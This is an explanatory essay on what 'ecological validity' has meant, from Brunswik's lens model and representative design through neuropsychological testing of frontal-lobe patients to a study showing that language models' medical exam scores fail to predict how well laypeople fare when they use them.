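# What "ecological validity" has meant, from Brunswik's representative design to neuropsychology and AI evaluation

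## What a test score is supposed to say about life outside the test

Ecological validity is a term from psychology for how a test or experiment relates to the world outside it. Psychologists have used it since the 1940s, mostly when they doubt that a laboratory result holds in ordinary life. Clinicians apply it to tests for people with brain injuries, and AI researchers have recently begun applying it to tests of AI systems. The term has no agreed definition. It has been used for at least four different properties, and a test can have one of them without the others.

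A patient can score well on clinical tests and still struggle with everyday tasks. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes three people with head injuries that involved the prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence. Two also did well on various tests for frontal damage, so they looked more or less unimpaired in the clinic. Shallice and Burgess then gave the patients errands on a London street, such as buying a brown loaf and a packet of fruit pastilles and finding out what they needed to know to send a postcard, while spending as little as possible. The errands were simple, but all three patients had severe difficulty with them, typically spending too long on single tasks. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation, and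 argued that the patients could not bring an intention back to mind after a delay unless something in front of them prompted it.

The clinic had missed this because the examiner does the organizing in standard tests. According to *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, Shallice and Burgess noted that these tests rarely give people a chance to organize their own behavior for more than a few minutes, or to juggle competing tasks. Clinicians call this mismatch between test scores and daily life the frontal lobe paradox. Another example is the accountant known as EVR, who kept an IQ above 130 after surgery on his frontal lobes but took hours over simple daily tasks. The paradox is well known, but the evidence for it is limited. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) found 28 relevant documents, only seven of them case studies, and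 six of those seven dated from before 2000. Case studies can establish that the pattern occurs, but not how often.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, score high enough on questions from the American medical licensing exam to pass it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) wrote ten short scenarios in which someone falls ill at home and gave them to three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Working alone from the full text, the models named at least one relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases. They chose the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, in 56.3%.

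The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK either to one of the models or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home (mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website). Chatbot users named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better. Chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, and the difference from the control group was too small to distinguish from chance.

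In the transcripts, information was lost in both directions between user and model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but they suggested about two conditions per conversation on average, only 34% of those suggestions were correct, and people were not good at choosing between them. The parallel with the patient is therefore loose, because his own abilities failed him on the street, whereas the chatbot's knowledge was intact but got lost in the exchange with the user. In both cases, though, someone who saw the good score would have expected a good result.

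### Four questions under one name

When someone calls a test "ecologically valid", they may be answering any of these:

| Question | Name for the property | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a cue signal the thing in the world? | Ecological validity in Brunswik's sense | The correlation between the cue and the thing, across the situations an organism meets |
| Did the researcher sample the situations? | Representative design | A stated population of situations, and an account of how the researcher drew from it |
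| Does the test look and feel like life? | Realism | A comparison of its tasks, materials and setting with those of daily life |
| Does the score predict life? | Predictive validity | Scores set against an outcome measure, that is, a record of real functioning |

Egon Brunswik (1903–1955), the psychologist who coined the term, trained in Vienna and spent the later part of his career at the University of California, Berkeley. He thought of psychology as the study of how organisms cope with uncertain environments, and he wanted a number for how far an organism could trust each piece of information from its senses.

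One participant in the chatbot study explained a decision by how confident the AI had seemed, which is a good example of what Brunswik meant. The confident tone is a cue that may or may not signal correct advice. If confident answers are usually right and hesitant ones usually wrong, across all the answers people get, the cue has high ecological validity in Brunswik's sense. If chatbots sound equally sure of everything, it has none. Ecological validity in this sense is a property of the environment, not of an experiment.

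Representative design was a separate idea of Brunswik's, about how to run a study so that its results carry over to a chosen set of situations. Later psychologists confused the two ideas, then used "ecological validity" to mean realism. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) found the term applied to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories, methods and data, rarely with a definition. Some of the definitions it did find don't fit neatly into any row of the table. The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, for instance, asked whether the setting has the properties the investigator assumes. By his definition, a strange laboratory room is a good place to study how children react to strange rooms, but not how they behave at home.

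### Correlation, sampling and error

Two of the four questions are answered with a correlation, usually written *r*, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1, all cases lie on a rising straight line; at 0, a straight-line forecast of one quantity from the other is no better than guessing the average every time. To compute *r*, one converts each value to its distance above or below its average, measured in standard deviations (the standard deviation is the typical distance from the average), then multiplies the two numbers for each case and averages the products.

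Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained, which is how much of the spread in one quantity goes along with the other. A correlation of 0.5 explains 25% of the variance, but it helps only a little in judging a single person. The typical error in predicting someone's daily functioning from their test score is only about 13% smaller than the error from guessing the average for everyone (the error is multiplied by √(1 − *r*²), here 0.87).

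A correlation also doesn't show whether one set of scores is higher than the other. Bean and colleagues scored their three models on 236 licensing-exam questions that matched the ten scenarios, and compared the results with how well people chose a course of action with the same model's help. The exam score was higher in 26 of 30 pairings of model and scenario. The more serious problem was that the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. A constant gap could be corrected by subtracting it from the exam scores, but this one could not.

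In statistics, a population is the whole set of things a researcher wants to draw conclusions about, and these need not be people. Researchers usually can't measure all of it, so they measure a sample. If they draw the sample at random, they can work out how far its average is likely to be from the population's. The usual measure of this is the standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many cases. In the chatbot study, participants chose the right course of action in 43.0% of 2,400 responses. The standard error is √(0.43 × 0.57 / 2,400), about one percentage point, and the customary margin of two standard errors gives the ±2.0 points that the researchers report.

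That margin covers only the choice of people, not how the results might have changed with ten other scenarios. Bean and colleagues chose participants to match UK demographics, but the scenarios were written by three doctors working from national guideline summaries. The doctors settled on common conditions that a layperson could describe, and revised each text until they all agreed that the right response was unambiguous. These were sensible choices for an experiment that needed an answer key, but they probably excluded the murky cases, where people might most want help. Because the ten situations were picked by hand, no standard error can be computed for them that refers to a population of situations outside the study, which is the problem representative design is meant to solve.

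### The other validities

Researchers have several more kinds of validity, and "ecological" often stands in for one of them.

A study has internal validity when a difference between its groups comes from what the researcher varied. Random assignment is the main safeguard, but unequal dropout can undo it. Bean and colleagues therefore checked that the 101 people who quit after the experiment itself had begun were spread about evenly over the four groups.

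External validity is whether a finding holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. The chatbot result covers only laypeople, written scenarios in place of real symptoms, and models from 2024. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), but doubt that users will necessarily benefit. Other trials have had different results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for students without one. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of those whose clinicians had none, a difference well within chance. These results don't contradict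 each other, because the trials involved different users and tasks and measured different outcomes, from exam-style diagnoses to patients' health two weeks later.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is named after. Clinicians use timed tests to measure executive functions, the mental abilities people need to plan, switch between tasks, hold back responses and pursue goals. Someone who draws slowly will do badly on some of these tests however well they plan. Suchy, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Six elements test vs D-KEFS*, therefore built a separate speed score from the simplest parts of a battery of these tests and allowed for it when they analyzed the rest.

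Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts something measured later. If the outcome is measured at the same time as the test, the term is concurrent validity. Criterion validity covers both. Face validity is only whether the test looks as if it measures what it claims to. It helps get patients to cooperate, and it can be checked just by looking at the test.

### A test can resemble life without predicting it

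None of the four properties in the table implies another. People most often confuse resemblance and prediction, which neuropsychologists eventually named verisimilitude and veridicality. Suchy and colleagues compared the two by giving a lifelike test and a conventional one to 93 people aged 60 to 85 who lived independently. The lifelike test was the Modified Six Elements Test, a pencil-and-paper descendant of the shopping errands. People get ten minutes, which is too little time to finish, for six small jobs (dictating stories, doing sums, naming pictured objects). They have to try some of each without doing two of the same type in a row. The conventional test consisted of four subtests from the D-KEFS battery, which involve things hardly anybody does at home, like connecting numbers and letters in alternation or producing as many words as possible under a rule.

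The researchers measured outcomes with a questionnaire about independence, timed practical tasks in the laboratory such as making change, and three weeks of chores at home, in which participants paid bills and cancelled appointments within time windows that changed daily. The unlifelike battery correlated with all three measures. The lifelike test correlated only with the home chores, and that correlation lost statistical significance once the researchers removed two participants with signs of mild impairment. When they entered both tests together, the battery explained a further 12% of the variance in the home chores, 25% in the laboratory tasks and 9% in the questionnaire, while the lifelike test added nothing to the battery.

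This is good evidence that a test can predict behavior outside the test without resembling it. It is weaker evidence against the lifelike test, which did predict something and had two problems unrelated to its realism. Most of these healthy volunteers scored near its maximum, and its scores are unstable. In earlier studies that gave it twice to the same people, the two sets of scores correlated at only .43 to .48, compared with .90 for the battery. Such low reliability limits how strongly a test can correlate with anything else.

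The chatbot study offers a cleaner case of resemblance without prediction. Bean and colleagues reran their experiment with a language model playing each patient, a method that other researchers had proposed as a more realistic benchmark than exam questions. It is more realistic, because the simulated patient has to describe a problem in conversation, using a layperson's vocabulary. Yet in naming conditions, the simulated patients' success on a scenario showed no clear relation to the real participants' success on it. The slopes linking them were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for the three models, where a slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point rise among simulated patients went with a ten-point rise among real people. For choosing a course of action, the relation was weak, with slopes from 0.20 to 0.33. Each slope rests on only ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide and a modest relation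 is still possible.

Conventional tests did well with Suchy's volunteers and badly with the London patients, but the two findings are compatible. A battery that explains a quarter of the variance in daily functioning, which is a respectable result, leaves three quarters unexplained, so a person can score well and still be unable to get through a shopping list. The populations also differed, since the volunteers were healthy retirees and the patients had frontal injuries. This is partly why Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2006), in *The case for the development and use of “ecologically valid” measures*, wanted clinicians to build tests by starting from everyday functions. They argued that many standard tests began as laboratory procedures within theories that the field has since abandoned. That is a reason to expect lifelike tests to predict better for some patients, but whether they do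 has to be checked by comparing scores with outcomes.

Sampling is also separate from realism. A researcher could photograph whatever a volunteer is looking at, at random moments through the week, and then show the pictures on a laboratory screen to someone with their head on a chin rest. The situations would be properly sampled, even though the experience would be nothing like life. The ten medical scenarios are roughly the reverse, because their content is everyday but they were picked by hand. The correlation Brunswik first had in mind doesn't depend on tests at all. Large objects tend to cast large images on the retina, but so do small objects nearby, and how reliably image size indicates object size in a given environment is settled before a psychologist measures it.

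## Brunswik's lens model and the first meaning of ecological validity (1934 to 1964)

A matchbox in the hand and a house across a field can cast images of the same size on the retina, so nobody could tell them apart from the image alone. Adults almost never confuse such objects, but children sometimes do. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz remembered that, as a child, he mistook people on the balcony of a church steeple for dolls.

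Psychologists call the adult's ability size constancy. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, took it as the model for what perception does in general. An animal needs to know about distant things, such as food, enemies and tools, but it receives only light, sound and pressure at the surface of its body. Brunswik called the properties of the things distal variables and the information that reaches the senses proximal cues. The animal has to use the cues to judge the distal variable.

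Brunswik named his approach probabilistic functionalism. It is functionalist because it asks how well an organism's perceptions and actions serve it in its surroundings, and probabilistic because a cue only makes some state of the world more or less likely. The uncertainty comes from the organism's limited information, not from physics. An object's size and distance exactly determine the size of its image, but the organism has only the image and has to guess the other two.

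The psychologists Clark Hull, who was trying to build a general mathematical theory of behavior, and Kurt Lewin objected. Both wanted psychology to look for strict laws, and Hull understood Brunswik to be denying that such laws existed. Brunswik answered that he didn't doubt the existence of laws, but he doubted that psychology should be looking for them, because an organism's relation to distant things depends on unreliable cues and will therefore always be a matter of averages. The disagreement is partly about subject matter. It is reasonable to look for strict laws when studying how the eye and brain work, but finding out how often people are right about the world requires statistics.

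An organism can still do very well with unreliable cues if it has several. In 1933 Holaday had ten people judge the sizes of cubes at different distances while he removed distance cues step by step. He scored them with a ratio that is 1 when people judge the cube's real size and 0 when they go by the size of its image. In ordinary light the average was .88, whether they used one eye or both. In a dark room, where they saw only dim squares, it was .75 with both eyes and .52 with one, as long as they could move their heads slightly. When they used one eye and kept their heads still on a chin rest, it fell to .15. Using the second eye helped only in the dark, so how much a cue matters depends on which others are available.

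### The lens model

Brunswik's diagram of this situation became known as the lens model. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, explain it with the example of someone judging another person's age.

Suppose a woman guesses the ages of a hundred strangers. The distal variable is each stranger's actual age, which she can't see. She can see cues such as hair color, skin condition, posture and clothing, and her guess, based on these cues, is the response. In the diagram, the age is on the left, the guess is on the right and the cues are in a column between them. Lines spread out from the age to the cues and meet again at the guess, much as a convex lens focuses light from one point onto another.

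Three correlations describe how well this works:

| Term | What it correlates | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological validity | A cue and the distal variable | Greyness of hair and actual age |
| Cue utilization | A cue and the response | Greyness of hair and guessed age |
| Achievement | The response and the distal variable | Guessed age and actual age |

Each correlation is taken across the hundred strangers, so neither achievement nor ecological validity can be calculated from a single stranger. One observer is enough, however, because the cases are the strangers being judged, whereas in an ordinary psychological study they are the participants.

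Brunswik borrowed the word "ecological" from botany and zoology, where it refers to a species' natural habitat. The habitat determines a cue's validity. If most people over fifty start dyeing their hair, for example, grey hair becomes a worse sign of age. An observer who still relies on it will guess less accurately, even though her eyesight and habits haven't changed.

Brunswik expected the order of utilization to match the order of validity in a well-adjusted organism, so that it relied most on its best cue and least on its worst. But he knew that people can ignore a good cue or rely on a bad one, and he thought reliance on bad cues was probably common in social stereotypes.

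His work on faces suggests the same. In 1937 he and his colleague Reiter published a study with 189 schematic drawings of faces that differed in the height of the forehead, the distance between the eyes, and the placing of the nose and mouth. Ten people ranked the drawings for seven qualities, including intelligence, energy and likability. On average, they ranked faces with high foreheads more favorably on every quality. Another psychologist later showed the ten most extreme drawings to 247 people, who agreed with the original impressions 88% of the time. A drawing has no real intelligence, so these studies could measure only utilization. The cues mattered much less in real faces. With photographs chosen to match the drawings' proportions, agreement fell to 63%, still somewhat above chance.

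Brunswik then measured all three correlations for real people. He used photographs of 46 soldiers on an army training program at Berkeley, all in identical clothing and standing to attention. Twenty-five students who had never met the soldiers rated the photographs for intelligence, energy, likability and good looks. To estimate the soldiers' actual traits, Brunswik had them rate one another, as they all knew each other well, and for intelligence he also had scores on two tests.

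The students' ratings of intelligence had practically no relation to the soldiers' intelligence, however Brunswik measured it. For energy and likability, achievement was about .35, just large enough to distinguish from chance with 46 faces. Much of the failure was due to weak cues, since none of the physical features he picked as most promising, such as height, correlated with intelligence at much above .25. The students' ratings of different traits nevertheless correlated with each other at between .6 and .85, so a soldier who looked likable to them usually looked intelligent too.

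The result for intelligence is less solid than the others because the soldiers' ratings and the two tests agreed poorly with each other, and a cue can't correlate well with a poorly measured trait. But it fits earlier research, which had mostly found correlations of .10 or .15 between intelligence and features such as height. By contrast, Brunswik reported an achievement of about .99 for one student who estimated the sizes of things she came across during her day.

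### Rats, weights and unreliable rewards

If cues in nature are unreliable, animals should be able to learn from unreliable cues. Most learning experiments of the time couldn't show this because experimenters always put the food on the right, or always behind the black door. Brunswik complained in 1943 that such arrangements were not representative of an animal's environment.

In an experiment published in 1939, Brunswik had put rats in a T-shaped maze and rewarded them on both sides, but more often on one. The rats learned to prefer the better side when it held a reward 75% of the time and the other side 25%, but not when the split was 67% to 33%. Brunswik described this as a threshold for probability, like the thresholds psychologists had long measured for lengths and weights. He had run only a short series of trials, so the threshold might have been lower with more time to learn.

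The lens model's measure fits this experiment well, with the side of the maze as the cue and food as what it signals. If a rat tries both sides equally often, the correlation between side and food equals the difference between the two reward rates. So the rats learned a cue with a validity of .50 but not one with a validity of about .33.

People can learn a cue with an ecological validity of .33, at least for a while. In 1951 Brunswik and Herma had 36 people lift pairs of weights. The heavier weight was on one side two thirds of the time, and in some trials the two weights were equal. People began to judge the equal weights as different, which showed that they had come to expect a heavier weight on one side. The illusion was strongest at the eleventh trial and then faded, even though the side was still as good a cue as before. Brunswik wasn't sure why. People may stop trusting a cue that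 is often wrong, or an illusion may be a poor test of what someone has learned.

Both experiments show that organisms can learn from a cue that is often wrong. They can't show how often cues are usually right, because Brunswik set the validity himself.

### Measuring cues without a subject

Researchers have to measure cues to find out how valid they are. Brunswik raised this question in a German book in 1934, and by the 1950s he had collaborators working on it. These studies need no participants, because a cue's validity doesn't depend on anyone perceiving it.

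Stanford Seidner, a doctoral student, studied distance cues. He picked random points in pictures chosen at random from a popular magazine and estimated, on a five-point scale, how far away each point had been in the real scene. He then checked whether features of the picture correlated with distance. Height in the picture correlated at about .6, since things higher up in a picture tend to be farther away. Filled space, the number of distinguishable items between two points, correlated at about .4, and brightness at about .2.

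Seidner had only 75 instances of each cue, from 12 pictures. Even if the 75 had been independent, the standard error would have been around .11, so the figure for brightness was barely distinguishable from zero. Brunswik warned that the numbers might need considerable revision, and they did. For a second study, Seidner used 30 photographs of scenes from one person's daily routine. Seidner went to the places in the photographs and measured the distances for 20 random points in each picture.

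| Cue for greater distance | First study | Second study, with sky | Second study, without sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher in the picture | .61 | .41 | .21 |
| More items in between | .42 | .10 | .15 or .22, depending on the measure |
| Brighter | .23 | .39 | −.06 |

The sky accounts for most of the difference. It is bright and at the top of the picture, and Seidner had to give it some large fixed distance. Brightness is nearly as good a cue to distance as height when the sky is included, but useless when it is left out. Both results are correct for the set of points they refer to, and which one matters depends on whether the organism ever needs to judge how far away the sky is. A cue therefore has a separate ecological validity for each environment, and the researcher has to specify the environment.

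Brunswik counted any correlation above .08 as statistically significant in the second study because it had 600 points. But the points came from only 30 pictures, and points in the same picture have a lot in common, so the real threshold was probably higher. The smallest correlations in the table are therefore weak evidence.

Brunswik and Kamiya (1953), in *Ecological cue-validity of proximity and of other Gestalt factors*, applied the same method to a rival theory. The Gestalt psychologists had shown that people group things by certain rules, such as nearness. For example, two parallel lines that are close together tend to look like the edges of one object. The Gestalt psychologists thought these rules came from the way the brain organizes itself and had little to do with experience. Brunswik and Kamiya asked whether lines that are close together do tend to belong to the same object. If so,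 people could have learned the rule from experience.

They measured the gap between neighboring parallel lines in seven stills from a well-known film, reproduced in a magazine. This gave them 892 pairs of lines. In 334 pairs, both lines were edges of one solid object, such as a tree trunk or the crown of a hat, and the gap was typically 1.2 millimeters. In another 171, the lines bounded an empty space between objects, such as a doorway, and the gap was typically 2.8 millimeters. The remaining pairs were ornamental stripes, shadows, and objects partly hidden behind others.

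When Brunswik and Kamiya compared only solid objects with empty spaces, the correlation between nearness and belonging together was .34, but across all 892 pairs it was .12. Shadows were the main reason for the drop, because many were thin strips along the edges of objects, and for them the correlation was negative (−.22). Brunswik suspected that the strong artificial lighting had produced more such shadows than one would normally see.

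So nearness is a real but weak cue. It explains about 12% of the variance in the easier comparison and between 1% and 2% in the full set. Both correlations were highly significant by the usual test, but that test treats the 892 pairs of lines as independent, and they came from seven scenes that a crew had lit and composed for a single film. The figures are better evidence that the method works than of how useful nearness is in ordinary life.

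Brunswik was also cautious about what this meant for the Gestalt theory, because finding that nearness has some validity shows only that people could have learned to group by it. He added that the case for learning would be much weaker if people grouped by nearness just as strongly in surroundings where it had no validity. He and Kamiya had not tested this and had no participants whose utilization they could measure.

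The same gap weakens his claim that utilization follows validity. For distance cues, he compared Seidner's validities with utilization figures from a 1925 laboratory study by Schriever, who had shown people stereoscopic drawings in which the cues contradicted each other. The strongest cue in that study was overlap, where one object partly covers another. Brunswik thought this fitted his claim because overlap was probably an extremely valid cue, but Seidner's figures didn't include it. The match between validity and utilization was therefore still mostly a hypothesis when Brunswik died in 1955.

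### The lens model equation

The lens model shows what to measure, but the diagram doesn't say how the measurements combine. If a judge does badly, the cues may be poor, or she may be using them in the wrong proportions, or she may be inconsistent. An equation published in 1964, nine years after Brunswik's death, separates these possibilities:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Here r is achievement, the correlation between the judge's guesses and the truth. To find the other terms, a researcher computes two weighted sums of the cues, one that best predicts the truth and one that best predicts the guesses.

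- **Re** is the correlation between the truth and its best prediction from the cues. It measures how predictable the environment is.
- **Rs** is the correlation between the guesses and their best prediction from the cues. It measures how consistently the judge's guesses follow the cues.
- **G** is the correlation between the two predictions. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues in the same proportions as the environment does.
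- **C** is the correlation between what the two predictions miss.

The equation follows from splitting each guess and each true value into a part that the cues predict and a leftover. Because of the way the predictions are made, the leftovers are always uncorrelated with the cues, and so with both predictions. The guesses can therefore correlate with the truth only through the two predictions, which gives the term with G, or through the two leftovers, which gives the term with C. The factors Re, Rs and the square roots are the sizes of those parts, measured in standard deviations.

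Suppose the woman guessing ages has two uncorrelated cues, wrinkled skin with an ecological validity of .6 and grey hair with .4. (In reality the cues would be correlated, which changes how one calculates Re, Rs and G but not the equation.) She relies mostly on hair, the less valid cue, with a utilization of .6, against .3 for skin.

With uncorrelated cues, Re is the square root of .6² + .4², or .72, and Rs is the square root of .3² + .6², or .67. G is .87. If C is 0, her achievement is .87 × .72 × .67, or .42. In this case, it can be found more quickly by multiplying each cue's validity by its utilization and adding the results: .6 × .3 + .4 × .6 = .42.

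| What she changes | Skin | Hair | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .30 | .60 | .42 |
| Swaps the two cues | .60 | .30 | .48 |
| Weights them in perfect proportion | .56 | .37 | .48 |
| Keeps her proportions but becomes perfectly consistent | .45 | .89 | .63 |
| Perfect proportion and perfect consistency | .83 | .55 | .72 |

Better matching takes her from .42 to .48, and getting the order right achieves nearly all of that. Becoming consistent helps her much more, even with the wrong proportions. Matching adds less partly because G was already high. She reads both cues in the right direction, so she isn't far off even when she mixes them badly. If she had read one backwards, for instance by taking grey hair as a sign of youth, G would have been low and better matching would have helped a lot.

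She can't get beyond .72 with these two cues, however well she uses them, unless C is above 0. C will be above 0 if she picks up something the researcher didn't measure, such as the stranger's voice, or if she combines the cues in some useful way that a weighted sum misses. A C of .3 would raise her original .42 to .57. The limit also means that the students with the photographs may not have lacked skill. If the visible features had almost no relation to intelligence, then Re was small and being good at reading faces wouldn't have helped them much.

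The equation describes judgments but does not prove how someone made them. The woman may have responded to something that goes along with hair without ever thinking about hair, and the correlations would look the same. The equation also needs many judgments for each cue. With a long list of cues and few cases, a weighted sum can fit almost anything, and both Re and Rs will come out too high.

### Why an experiment could not be "ecologically valid"

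In this scheme, stating an ecological validity requires naming a cue, the distal variable it signals, and an environment. An experiment isn't a cue, so the term "ecological validity" doesn't apply to it.

A low value wasn't a criticism either. Holleman and colleagues point out that Brunswik expected people to get by on many cues of limited validity, and that he used the term to record how limited each one was. The value also doesn't depend on how lifelike a study is. Seidner's first figures came from magazine pictures and Brunswik and Kamiya's from film stills, with no perceivers involved.

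An experimenter can also change the validities of cues inside the laboratory. If the food in a maze is always on the right, the right-hand side has a validity of 1 as a cue to food. If the experimenter makes two things that normally go together vary independently, the validity of one as a cue to the other is 0. In the rat's usual surroundings, the validities of such cues would be somewhere in between. Brunswik complained that the experiments of his day changed cue validities in this way, and his remedy was representative design.

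Brunswik mostly applied the term to cues, but he also offered "ecological validity of a response" as another name for achievement. Achievement is still a correlation with something in the world, measured across many situations, and it describes a judge and an environment rather than a study.

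## Representative design, or sampling situations as carefully as people (1943 to 1956)

Brunswik wanted psychologists to sample situations the way they already sampled people. A researcher who wants to know how adults in general perform doesn't test only three friends, but the same researcher will use three pictures, or one maze, and then write about perception or learning in general. Under representative design, the researcher names the situations to which the result should apply and draws cases from them, leaving their features combined as they are in nature. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, states the underlying rule that researchers may generalize only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. Kenneth Hammond championed Brunswik's methods for decades, and his account of the early disputes is partisan.

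### Many judges and few people to judge

Brunswik accused his colleagues of a double standard because they sampled many judges but few people to be judged. His best examples came from research on whether people can judge intelligence from appearance. In 1927 Gaskill, Fenton and Porter showed 12 children to 274 judges, and in 1938 Estes showed films of 15 students to 323 judges. Laird went furthest in 1925, when he cited a newspaper report about a crowd that had failed to tell a railroad president from a "feeble-minded criminal" while both men sat on a stage. He took this as proof that nobody can judge intelligence or character from appearance.

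The number of people hardly matters here, because they all saw the same two men. If the criminal happened to have a dignified face, a thousand of them would have been wrong for the same reason.

If judged and real intelligence were completely unrelated, the correlation between them in a sample of 12 children would still have a standard error of 1/√11, or .30, so chance alone would produce a correlation beyond ±.5 in about one study in ten. Adding judges would make each child's average rating more precise, but the sample would still be 12 children.

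A small sample of photographs may explain an odd result that Brunswik found in the literature. Hollingworth had 25 men and 25 women judge 20 photographs. When he pooled each group's ratings, they correlated with real intelligence at .51 on average, far above what other researchers had reported. Brunswik pooled his students' ratings of 46 soldiers in the same way and got correlations between zero and .1. The two studies also used different people and different measures of intelligence, so the small sample is the most likely explanation but not a certain one.

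A few researchers had done better. In 1921 Anderson had 12 judges rate photographs of 69 employees of one firm, which is roughly the right balance between judges and people judged. But the problem persisted. In 1954 Hammond criticized a prominent study of how examiners affect the people they test, because it had many test-takers but only two examiners. By his count in 1998, a leading journal of social psychology was still publishing several studies a year with this flaw.

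### Two margins of error

If a study samples both people and things, its result has two margins of error. In his soldier study, Brunswik worked out both for the halo effect, the students' tendency to rate a likable-looking soldier as intelligent too.

| If someone repeated the study with | Sample | Correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New students and the same photographs | 25 students | .57 | .04 |
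| New photographs and the same students | 46 soldiers | .62 | .09 |

The two correlations differ slightly because he got one by calculating a correlation for each student and averaging the results, and the other by averaging the students' ratings before correlating them. Either way, the halo effect is many standard errors from zero, so it would probably also appear with other students and other soldiers.

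The uncertainty from the photographs is more than twice as large, though, and testing more students would not reduce it. Testing 250 would cut the .04 to about .01 but leave the .09 unchanged. To halve the .09, Brunswik would have needed photographs of 184 soldiers. He suspected that situations usually contribute more uncertainty than people do, because individuals are probably more alike than situations are, but he had no measurements to support this.

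Brunswik called generalization to other people populational generality and generalization to other situations ecological generality. Ecological generality is close to what many psychologists now mean by "ecological validity". His colleague Rheem Jarrett, who read the proofs, suggested merging the two standard errors into a single test, as psychologists eventually did. Brunswik agreed that the two were intertwined but wanted to keep situations visible as a separate concern.

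### Tied and untied variables

Psychologists took their experimental method from physics, varying one thing while holding everything else constant to see what changes. Brunswik thought this often fails to isolate anything when the subject is an organism dealing with distant objects.

His example was the Galton bar, a nineteenth-century test in which someone compares the two halves of a horizontal bar. Both halves are at the same distance, so the longer half also casts the longer image on the retina. Real length and image length therefore correlate perfectly. The experimenter believes he has varied one thing, but he has varied several together and can't tell whether the person responds to real length or image length.

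The bar measures very fine discrimination, down to differences of about one part in 40, and this skill has little to do with judging size in ordinary surroundings. Thurstone tested nearly 200 people on a close equivalent of the bar and on the ability to see the true size, shape and color of objects despite changes in distance, angle and light. The correlations were −.06, −.04 and .03.

Psychologists were just starting to use factorial design, a method the statistician Ronald Fisher had worked out for varying several things at once. The experimenter picks a few levels of each variable and tests every combination. Crutchfield and Tolman, for instance, studied rats pulling strings for food. They varied five variables, including the length of the string and the time since the rat had last eaten, at three levels each, and used one rat for each of the 3⁵, or 243, combinations.

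Brunswik counted this as progress, because it can show that one variable matters more when another is present. But testing every combination equally often forces the correlation between any two variables to zero, whatever it is in nature. Some combinations may never occur outside the laboratory, and the experiment gives them as much weight as the common ones.

The experimenter's choice of levels also affects which variable looks important. If the strings are all short and differ only slightly in length, while hunger ranges from none to near starvation, hunger will seem to matter far more. Other levels could reverse the order. A factorial experiment can show that two variables matter, but it can't show how much each matters in an animal's life unless the levels cover the range the animal meets there, ideally with each level appearing as often as the animal meets it.

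Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson (2020), in *Keep it real*, make a similar argument about neuroscience. They picture a space with one dimension for each variable, in which the combinations that occur in nature form a surface. An experimenter who fixes some variables and uncouples others may unknowingly test combinations that lie off this surface. Their evidence includes work on the primary visual cortex, where the tuning of neurons differs substantially between natural scenes and artificial patterns. They consider controlled experiments necessary for testing hypotheses but think researchers should get the hypotheses from natural situations.

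Brunswik also granted that systematic experiments can show that something is possible, though not how common it is. Meeting one wife who is taller than her husband teaches the same limited lesson. In the 1920s Gottschaldt showed people simple line figures hundreds of times and found that they still mostly failed to notice them inside larger designs. Gestalt psychologists concluded that experience has little influence on how people organize what they see. By Brunswik's reasoning, Gottschaldt had shown only that experience can be outweighed under certain conditions, with designs that held together unusually well. Often a researcher only needs to show that something can happen, and in those cases Brunswik saw no need to sample situations.

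During the Second World War, American military medical examiners tested recruits' depth perception by having them line up rods at equal distance, with nearly every cue removed except the difference between the two eyes' images. Brunswik reported, without giving figures, that experts agreed the scores had no appreciable correlation with how well flyers did at tasks such as landing. He thought nobody should have expected one, since the cues in the test and the cues in the cockpit had almost nothing in common. But he wrote that a seemingly unrelated test should be preferred if the statistics showed it predicted better, so a good test didn't have to resemble flying.

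### A student's ordinary day

To show that sampling situations was possible, Brunswik published a survey of size constancy in 1944. An experimenter stopped a university student from time to time during her daily routine, so neither of them chose what there was to see. Each time, she wrote down estimates for whatever length was most prominent in her view. She estimated how big the thing really was, how big it would be in a perspective drawing (in effect, the size of its image on the retina), both of these again as if she had bet money on the answer, and how far away it was. The experimenter also wrote down estimates before measuring everything.

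This produced 174 situations. Brunswik analyzed the 93 in which the length ran at right angles to the student's line of sight, because a slanted object raises the separate problem of judging its shape.

Her estimates of real size correlated with the measured sizes at about .99, and at .98 after Brunswik statistically removed the influence of image size. Judging the size of the image in her eye was much harder, with correlations from .57 to .85 and some estimates off by a factor of ten. People are evidently much better at judging the size of an object than the size of its image in the eye.

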